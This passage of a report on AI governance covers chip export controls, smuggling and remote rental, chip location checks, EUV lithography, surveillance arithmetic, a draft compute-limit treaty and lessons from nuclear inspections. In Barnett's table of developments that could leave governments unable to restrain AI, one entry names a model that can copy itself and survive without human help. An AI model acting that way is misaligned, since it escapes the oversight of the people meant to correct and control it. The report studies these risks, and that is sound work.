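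Export controls can also fail at the factory. Galeev and Sastry note that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, may have produced millions of restricted AI chips for Huawei. A Chinese chip designer doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can order them through another company without the manufacturer noticing the connection.

Chinese companies can use export-controlled chips without importing them by renting remote access to data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia. This was generally legal until November 2026. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, as saying that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax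 and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. He may be right, but he did not establish whether each company smuggled the chips or rented them.

The same company can be involved in both renting and smuggling. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of also diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Renting is still easier to stop than smuggling, because a government that finds a forbidden customer can have the account closed but can do very little about a chip already in a Chinese data centre.

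### How much smuggling matters

The number of chips that matters depends on what the buyer wants to train. The total computation in a training run is the number of chips, times their speed, times the share of that speed the software actually uses, times the length of the run in seconds. For 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, used at 40% for 90 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

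In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, then among the most compute-intensive models known. These 100,000 chips would need about 145 days to do the same amount of computation.

The 400 smuggled A100s fall far short of this standard. Each is about a third as fast as an H100, so all of them together would need more than 300 years to meet it. The $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case would buy about 62,500 chips if a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, enough for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Smuggling therefore matters at the frontier when it reaches tens of thousands of chips a year and one buyer can put them in one place. Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of 140,000 chips would be enough for a run close to Grok 4's size, but only if a single company had obtained nearly all of them. Several smaller buyers could not pool their chips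 without fast links between their sites.

A frontier developer also needs several times as much computing power for its experiments, and still more to serve customers. But licensed sales can exceed smuggling. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales to China in a single quarter would buy nearly as many chips as in the example.

A follower needs far fewer chips. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 2,048 H800s, a version that Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 rule barred it. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a company could match Grok 4's performance after three years with a twenty-seventh of the compute, or about 6,000 chips running for 90 days. Smuggling on a far smaller scale would be enough to supply those chips.

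### Checking where a chip is

The Commerce Department usually does not know where an exported chip ends up. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to find out.

The most demanding option is a signal between the chip and a trusted server. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the distance d to the chip is at most

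d = 300 × t / 2 km

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. He could still defeat the check by extracting the chip's key and using it to answer from another device in Singapore. He could also disconnect the chip, though the missing replies would give the authorities a reason to visit.

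On-site audits are simpler. If a buyer has sold off a tenth of its chips and an inspector looks for 30 serial numbers picked at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. But a buyer who knows the audit date in advance can borrow chips to fill the gaps. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) raises this objection to the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which refers to "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. The bill also lets the Commerce Department choose among audits, location signals and other methods, and gives it up to a year to act.

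The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its own software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. This makes the association's doubts about feasibility hard to maintain.

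Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills into the annual defence bill: the Chip Security Act, the Match Act on chip-making equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the three was law yet, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act's location checks would not catch a Chinese customer who rents a chip in Malaysia, because the chip is where it should be. Catching that customer would require checks on customers, as in the November rule.

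### The machines that print chips

If China could make enough advanced chips itself, controls on Nvidia's would hardly matter. The main obstacle is lithography, in which a machine called a scanner projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The smallest line it can print in one exposure is roughly

smallest line = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process. With k at 0.3, the best scanners that use deep ultraviolet light (193 nanometres, NA 1.35) print lines of about 43 nm. Standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners (13.5 nm, NA 0.33) print lines of about 12 nm.

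Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV scanners. Each scanner produces its light by firing a laser at some 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and guides that light with mirrors polished to within a fraction of a nanometre, because lenses would absorb it. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell one to China. Chinese factories partly make up for this by using older scanners to expose the same layer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips.

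In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year, using some parts from older ASML equipment. The machine could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for that was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its customers' first commercial EUV chips came 18 years later, in 2019. The Chinese team should need less time than that, because it knows the approach works and has people who have done it before. But even after the machine prints a few good chips, making it reliable enough to run day and night in a factory would take more time.

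The prototype shows that rivals can gain tacit knowledge through hiring despite an export control, at least enough to build a machine in a laboratory. Drawings and a few dozen experienced engineers help least with mass production, which also needs suppliers of mirrors, lasers and chemicals who can meet the same standards. Gilli and Gilli made a similar argument about fighter aircraft.

Scanners also make poor contraband because they need regular servicing. An earlier version of the Match Act would have banned ASML and other makers from servicing restricted machines already in China. The version in the defence bill lets them do so with American permission and gives US officials time to negotiate with allies before imposing rules on the allies' companies. ASML still expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

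### Did the controls slow China or push it forward?

Many critics believe that export controls drive the target country to build its own industry. The best statistical evidence for this comes from a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of certain products with military uses. Officials had dropped 18 of the 77 product categories in their draft of the rule. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

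The affected firms imported 89.5% less of the restricted products from the United States and 55.4% less overall, so they could not simply buy elsewhere. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3% relative to the comparison group. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before.

These effects are large, and the dropped products make a good comparison. But patents measure effort better than success. A firm that loses a supplier may file several patents on a worse substitute, and the study does not show how soon Chinese products matched the American ones. EUV scanners are also far harder to replace than most of the goods on the 2007 list.

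China wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 controls, and set up a large state fund for it in 2014. Its government was still holding back imports of Nvidia's H200 chip after Washington had approved them. Both facts cast doubt on the argument by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that unrestricted sales would have kept Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. The controls probably did make Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips they had previously avoided, which gave Chinese chipmakers revenue and demanding customers.

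There is good evidence that the chip shortage hurts Chinese companies. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was not money but the ban on advanced chips. Companies also pay smugglers and rent computers a thousand miles away, which they would not do if domestic chips were as good and plentiful as foreign ones. Merton thinks the clearest sign that CoCom worked was how hard Moscow lobbied against it. China's commerce ministry has likewise promised countermeasures to the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

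Despite the shortage, many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the frontier by only a few months. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with efficient methods, rented chips and, if the American accusations are right, large-scale distillation. The controls may have added some months to that lag, but nobody can observe how long it would have been without them. Their effect on hardware is easier to see, because China still has no EUV machine in production six or seven years after the rest of the industry started using them.

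Whether the controls were worth it depends partly on when advanced AI becomes dangerous or decisive. Suppose that China would have made competitive chips itself by 2036 without controls, and that the controls halve its computing power in the meantime but bring that date forward to 2033. The United States would gain a large advantage until 2033, then lose three years in which it could still have cut off China's supply. The controls would be worthwhile if the critical years come before 2030, but not if they come in the mid-2030s.

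## Could inspectors or a surveillance state find forbidden AI development?

Export controls can limit how many chips a rival has, but they don't reveal what the rival does with them. A government that wants to stop some kind of AI work everywhere must also catch people who do it in secret. How closely the government has to watch depends on what the work requires. Inspectors can concentrate on buildings full of rare machines if the work needs them, but they would have to watch everyone's home if anyone could do the work there.

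### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers a technology that anyone could use to cause mass destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. The urn may contain a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and no world body can reliably stop states. People's motives also differ so widely that a few would choose mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

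One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and that no punishment would deter them. In a population of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. He thinks censorship would only buy time, since others could rediscover the method. Governments could not remove glass and batteries from circulation. Even halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because for some technologies a few attackers, or even one, would be enough.

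The remaining option is to catch attackers before they act. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would take less than 1% of the world's economic output if its cost fell to about $140 per person per year. Encryption would not protect anyone, because the cameras would record what people typed.

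Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He says that his paper mostly leaves out the drawbacks and that he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. Such a system could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. Even a system the government kept switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever took power next. He considers it anyway because a reliable system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He suggests designs in which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can see the data.

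In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies that totalitarian rule radicalises people and so increases the number of would-be attackers. He names this effect after a character in a Chinese novel who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. If surveillance caught 90% of attackers but oppression made them 12 times as numerous, attacks would rise by 20%. The novel is not evidence of whether the real effect is anywhere near that large. Ćirković would instead map possible technologies so that governments could find the dangerous ones before anybody develops them, though such a map might help an attacker as much as a government.

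A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a forum essay about Bostrom's argument, points out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only in a narrow case, such as a pathogen with which one person could kill billions. Some of his critics attribute a stronger claim to him. Bostrom also says that watching citizens does little when governments have strong reasons to build the dangerous technology. A race between states to build advanced AI would be such a case, and stopping it would require an agreement whose members could check on each other.

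### Why rare offenders are hard to find

Surveillance on this scale also has a practical problem, because even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms when offenders are rare. If a share b of the population is guilty, the system detects a share d of the guilty and it wrongly flags a share f of the innocent, then the chance that a flagged person is guilty is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

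Suppose that 10 people in a million are working on forbidden AI. A system that detects 99% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 10 offenders and 10,000 innocent people, or a thousand innocent people for every offender. Bostrom thinks that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This system's ratio is ten times higher, although investigating a suspect is much less serious than jailing one.

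The investigations would also need a large staff. If two officers spent a month on each suspect, checking a million people every year would occupy about 1,700 officers. A country the size of the United States would need more than half a million officers.

Inspectors who watch buildings have an easier task. Suppose a country has 10,000 sites with enough power and cooling for a serious AI project, and five of them break the rules. A system that detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites would produce nearly 5 true alarms and about 100 false ones. Only about one alarm in 22 would be real, but a team can visit all 105 flagged buildings in a year.

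A second, independent check helps in both cases. If inspectors visiting those 105 sites also recognised 95% of violations and wrongly accused 1% of the innocent, they would identify four or five real violators and make about one false accusation. However, the calculation covers only sites on the list, so it leaves out any cluster in a building that nobody thought to include.

### What mass surveillance achieved

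After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency, reviewed the programme with access to classified material. In January 2014 it reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

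The programme came closest to success when it arguably helped to identify a suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Analysts usually started from a suspicious number and followed its contacts, which quickly brought in innocent people. If each number has 75 new contacts, three steps lead to over 420,000 numbers (75³). In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one, which cost about $100 million over four years and gave the FBI new information only twice.

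In July 2014 the same board took a very different view of surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This programme collects the contents of messages, but only those of chosen foreigners outside the United States and the people who communicate with them. It had about 90,000 targets in 2013. The board reviewed about 30 cases in which the programme had provided the first clue to an unknown terrorist or plot, and about 20 in which it had helped an existing investigation. In 2009, for instance, analysts watching the email account of a suspected extremist in Pakistan found a message from Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway.

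Section 702 analysts started with people they already had some reason to watch, so a larger share of what they found was worth following up. But the programme also gathers Americans' messages, and according to a court opinion released in 2023, the FBI had improperly searched the data more than 278,000 times.

East Germany relied much more on people. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. That is over 5,000 full-time staff per million inhabitants, three times the number needed for the check on a million people described above. Stasi informers betrayed escape plans and reported on almost every opposition group, and some became leaders of the groups they were watching. After the uprising of June 1953, the country had no comparable revolt for 36 years, though much of this must have been due to the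 Berlin Wall and Soviet troops.

The Stasi knew a lot about its opponents but could not keep the East German government in power. In June 1989 it counted about 2,500 active members of opposition groups, with a hard core of about 60. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Most of them had never belonged to such a group. The Stasi also had trouble guarding its own secrets. In 1979 Werner Stiller, an officer in its department for scientific espionage, defected to West Germany with thousands of pages of documents on film.

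This suggests that a police state could closely watch the AI researchers it already knows about. It would have more trouble noticing somebody new, and the most trouble watching its own trusted officers. The comparison is loose, because neither the Stasi nor the American programmes were looking for secret computing work.

### A limit that inspectors could check

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They think superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. They want to act while advanced AI still needs large numbers of specialized chips, to avoid having to watch everyone.

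The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 500 times. People could still run existing models, but anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep the chips at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary computer owners.

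The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but think the rest would fail without it. Without it, as better methods reduced the computing power needed for training, the limits on runs and clusters would have to keep falling until the authorities had to monitor home computers. They doubt that anyone could do this and consider it morally undesirable in any case. The controls on thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are therefore meant to prevent something closer to Bostrom's panopticon.

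Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they argue that an unrestricted race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be a greater danger to freedom. This argument can persuade only readers who think superintelligence is possible fairly soon. They also acknowledge that no government yet has the political will for such a treaty.

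*Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead calls for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. AI chips would report their own use to the new agency. Barnett and colleagues discuss a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. Rivals could verify the halt largely from outside, since a closed chip factory uses little power, but it would not affect chips that already exist.

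### What gives a large site away

The draft treaty takes on the largest clusters first because they can break the limit soonest. If each of n chips does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the time to reach the limit is

10²⁴ / (n × 10¹⁵) seconds

A cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in just over a day, while a cluster of 100 chips would need nearly four months. Scher and colleagues base the deadlines for registering clusters on these times, so that inspectors would reach most clusters before they could finish such a run.

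| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach the limit | Deadline to register | What would help most to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity data, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, undercover purchases, watching the black market |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Undercover purchases, watching the black market, payments to owners |

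The last column gives the judgement of Scher and colleagues rather than test results, but that judgement rests on how much power the chips use. An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, and turns nearly all of it into heat. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see its transmission lines, substations and cooling equipment. The owner could disguise it as an aluminium smelter, which uses similar amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to smelters too. A hundred chips use about 70 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket, and sixteen use about 11 kilowatts, similar to a fast home charger for an electric car.

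Purchases and staff can reveal a site that satellites miss. Chip makers and server companies know who their customers are, and a secret data centre still needs technicians to install its cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings. However, sales records do not cover smuggled chips, and 100,000 smuggled chips could fill a thousand clusters of 100 chips each.

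Inspectors who find the chips must also check how they are used, because the same chip can run an approved model or train a forbidden one. One solution is for each site to record how its chips are used and prove most of that record to inspectors. A training run at the limit takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so a run of that size would use just 1.3% of them. To rule one out, inspectors would need to account for almost 99% of the site's work, or almost 99.9% at a site ten times as large.

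Inspectors could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. This would hinder training, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, but it would still allow models to answer questions, since that only requires sending out text. Scher and Thiergart think that this would need only small changes to existing technology, while most of the methods they studied need years of development. Until those methods are ready, inspectors could make up for some of the missing technology with physical access to the sites, if governments allowed it.

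### Research, small clusters and finished models

New methods often begin with experiments that need very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed no more computing power than eight H100 chips. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

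Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a secret team would eventually want a large cluster, which helps inspectors. Scher would have them check the code of every training run at monitored sites for unfamiliar methods. He also estimates that only tens of thousands of people could contribute much to frontier research. If the treaty made such work a crime, he expects the total effort to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

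Scher lists 28 ways to check on research. For known companies, he favours software that reads code and reports possible violations without showing trade secrets to the inspectors. Inspectors could also stay on site, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. For secret projects, he rates intelligence work and whistleblowers highest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, with asylum for informants' families.

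Distributed training would make small clusters more dangerous. In theory, 100 clusters of 16 chips, each too small to need monitoring, could together reach the limit in about a week, but ordinary internet connections would slow them down. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for the traffic that distributed training produces, though a skilled team might be able to disguise that traffic.

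A finished model is even harder to control, because a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Developers also make many copies and save earlier versions during training, and nobody can prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. If someone trained a model too dangerous to use, inspectors would therefore have to watch even small clusters. This is why Barnett emphasizes stopping the training so strongly.

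### How governments could lose the option

Barnett describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. The table sorts them by how hard he thinks they would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI that need less training compute; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of a model that can copy itself and survive without human help |
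| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; chip production spreading to many places; distributed training; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as more countries becoming leaders in AI |
| Possible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; lack of enforcement |

The outlook in the table is worse for knowledge and finished models than for politics, because a government that refuses inspectors today may admit them next year, but nobody can make researchers forget a better training method. Some developments also lead to others. For example, if small clusters become dangerous, inspectors need access to many more buildings, which gives states more reason to refuse.

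Barnett concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell in advance that a model will be dangerous. He concludes that governments should start early, with measures such as tracking chips and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power rather than buy chips. A sceptic could use the same uncertainty to argue against this, since governments would bear the costs without knowing whether they had acted too early or too late. But the first steps are fairly cheap, and tracking chips would also help to enforce existing export controls.

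### What nuclear and biological inspectors missed

Inspectors learn little if they see only what their hosts declare, as happened in Iraq. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year and confirmed that its declared reactor fuel was still there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists in other buildings on the same site and at undeclared plants were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Their main method used large magnets, as one of the Manhattan Project's plants had. Western experts considered it obsolete and were not looking for it.

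After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. A defector described the magnet programme, and in June inspectors photographed trucks removing the equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September another team found documents on bomb design in a Baghdad building. When the inspectors refused to hand over the documents, Iraqi forces held them in a car park for four days. Iraq hid its biological weapons for longer. Inspectors became suspicious after learning that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted making biological agents in July 1995, and revealed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run its weapons programmes, defected the following month.

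In 2003, inspectors judged Iraq's weapons programmes more accurately than intelligence agencies did. UN and IAEA teams made hundreds of visits and found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. American and British officials insisted that Iraq was hiding weapons, relying partly on an informant known as "Curveball", who had invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. After the invasion, an American search team found no stockpiles.

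The public learned of Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, through informants. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group named it as a secret nuclear site, though Western intelligence may already have known. Private analysts then used commercial satellite images to identify it as a probable enrichment plant. Iran maintained that it had to declare a plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Inspectors first visited in February 2003, and samples they later wiped from surfaces there contained traces of highly enriched uranium. They also found traces at a Tehran workshop that Iran had renovated before letting them take samples. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop. But much of the highly enriched uranium had probably arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan.

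The Soviet biological weapons programme was much larger and stayed hidden longer. Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then expanded its secret work, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

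Western governments suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme but did not know its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in 1991 and saw equipment that fitted his account, but their hosts still denied that the programme existed. President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. That same year Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States and described the programme in detail.

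### Finding secret AI projects

In Iraq, Iran and the Soviet Union, inspectors rarely discovered a secret site by themselves. They learned where to look from informants and intelligence, then worked out which reports were true. In response to Iraq, the IAEA introduced an additional agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take samples, though only in countries that accept it. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, allowing short-notice inspections of any site in a member country, but according to Scher no member has ever asked for one.

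AI inspectors could visit a suspected data centre in the same way, but they would have less to find. Iran could not remove every particle of uranium from its workshop, but the owner of a data centre can delete a model's files and logs in minutes. AI inspectors would also need to arrive sooner. Inspectors first visited Natanz six months after it was publicly named, and in that time a cluster of 100 chips could complete one forbidden run and more than half of a second.

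Informants would therefore matter even more than they did for nuclear weapons, but their usefulness depends on how many people know about a project. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a secret project with 200 staff has about an 87% chance of exposure that year. With 10 staff, the chance is under 10%. The Soviet biological programme had thousands of times as many people and kept its scale secret for about 15 years, so 1% may be far too high for a country where informants fear for their families. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research before any treaty takes effect. A secret project could then manage with a room full of chips and a few trusted people, leaving hardly anyone who might report it.

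## Do states and laboratories limit themselves?

Inspectors would have far less to look for if governments and laboratories chose not to build dangerous AI. Governments and scientists have shown such restraint before. Most countries that explored nuclear weapons do not have them today, and in the 1970s biologists stopped some of their own experiments because they feared the consequences.

Self-limitation can mean giving up a technology, delaying it, or accepting rules that change little. People confuse these because each can begin with the same public promise. For example, if a country that has almost finished a nuclear bomb signs the same treaty as a country that never wanted one, only the first gives anything up.

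It is hard to tell whether a promise changed a country's behavior, because nobody can observe what the country would have done without it. A state or laboratory that destroys equipment or turns away customers is probably giving up something it wanted, which suggests real restraint. It also matters whether outsiders can check that the work has stopped, and whether it stays stopped once the original worry fades. A state or laboratory that keeps its staff, plans and equipment ready may only be delaying.

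### Countries that stopped short of the bomb

In the 1960s forecasters expected dozens of nuclear-armed states, but there are nine today, according to Scheinman (2021). In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Levite gave the United States most of the credit for the difference, because it had created a political climate that encouraged other countries to give up or restrain their programmes. But he thought some were "hedging", keeping the ability to build a bomb without deciding to build one, and that some might later change their minds.

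How often countries have given up on nuclear weapons depends on which countries we count. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, lists 31 that at least explored a weapons programme. Ten of them acquired deliverable weapons, and South Africa later gave its weapons up, so 22 of the 31 (71%) have none today. Summaries of Bleek's paper disagree on whether 16 or 17 of these countries launched a programme. If we count only those, the share without weapons drops to 44% or 47%.

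Some of these countries did not limit themselves but were stopped by other states. Iraq had to let inspectors dismantle its programme after losing a war, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union kept countries from getting the bomb by suppressing competition among nuclear suppliers. Other countries may have had no nuclear ambitions to give up. *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (Levite, 2019) concludes that alarmist intelligence estimates often attributed a desire for nuclear weapons to governments that had little or none.

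South Africa is the clearest case of a state giving up nuclear weapons, because it is the only country to have built its own and then dismantled them. It had six bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after taking office in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to escape its international isolation. It may also not have wanted to leave the bombs to a Black majority government. Monitoring had less effect. In 1977 a Soviet satellite detected preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and foreign pressure stopped the test, but South Africa went on to build the bombs. International inspectors confirmed the dismantling only afterwards.

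Sweden began nuclear weapons research after the Second World War and by the mid-1960s could probably have built a bomb within a few years. The governing Social Democrats were divided over whether to build one, and the armed forces realised that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional weapons. Swedish officials also expected American help if the Soviet Union attacked. The United States sold Sweden nuclear fuel and equipment on condition that Sweden did not use them for weapons, which made a bomb programme more expensive. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968.

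Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear weapons programmes, which Scheinman calls "presumed", after both had moved from military to civilian rule. Their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants in the late 1980s, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect both countries' nuclear facilities. Monitoring probably contributed more here than in South Africa or Sweden, because each country's main worry was the other. But Argentina and Brazil both kept their ability to enrich uranium.

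These cases suggest that states gave up the bomb mainly because they felt safer, wanted to spend the money on something else, or had a change of government. Broader studies support this. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) finds that lasting commitments to cooperation are the most effective way to encourage a state to abandon a programme, and that coercion is the most likely to backfire. The political scientists Mattiacci and Jones used a statistical model in which states can move away from nuclear weapons as well as towards them. They found that international rules against nuclear weapons discourage states from starting programmes but make those that have started less likely to stop. One likely reason is that only the most determined governments start a programme despite the rules. Scheinman warns that any such conclusion rests on a small sample, because so few states have built nuclear weapons.

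Most of these countries could still change their minds. The Carnegie Endowment names 13, including Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Sweden, that avoided or abandoned weapons programmes but have the money and skill to build weapons. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a country that stops short of building weapons may still deter an attacker because it could build a bomb in response, strike back later, or leave others unsure whether it already has one.

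Treaties alone are weak evidence of restraint. An essay republished by the history site Bunk calls the early NPT "more signal than barrier" because it lacked effective verification and states continued to hedge. Even so, states that sign give up a future option. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog, 2025) points out that no state can predict what weapons it will need decades from now, yet most have legally renounced nuclear ones.

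### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might create bacteria with new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. The group's leader, Paul Berg of Stanford, had already postponed his own experiment with a tumour virus. Other signatories, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped to invent the technique, so they were holding back work in which they had a lead.

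The pause was voluntary and covered only the experiments that worried the group most. Berg later recalled that everyone observed it. It lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The roughly 150 attendees, most of them scientists, agreed that nearly all the work could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would require more tightly sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments, such as those with the most dangerous pathogens, remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its funding.

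The scientists had several reasons to prefer rules to a ban. Nobody had shown that the danger was real, while the benefits looked close. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their collaborators had bacteria making human insulin. Graded precautions let most laboratories resume work, with more caution required for the riskiest experiments. The scientists also feared that if they did not write their own rules, politicians would write stricter ones. As years passed without an accident, the National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines.

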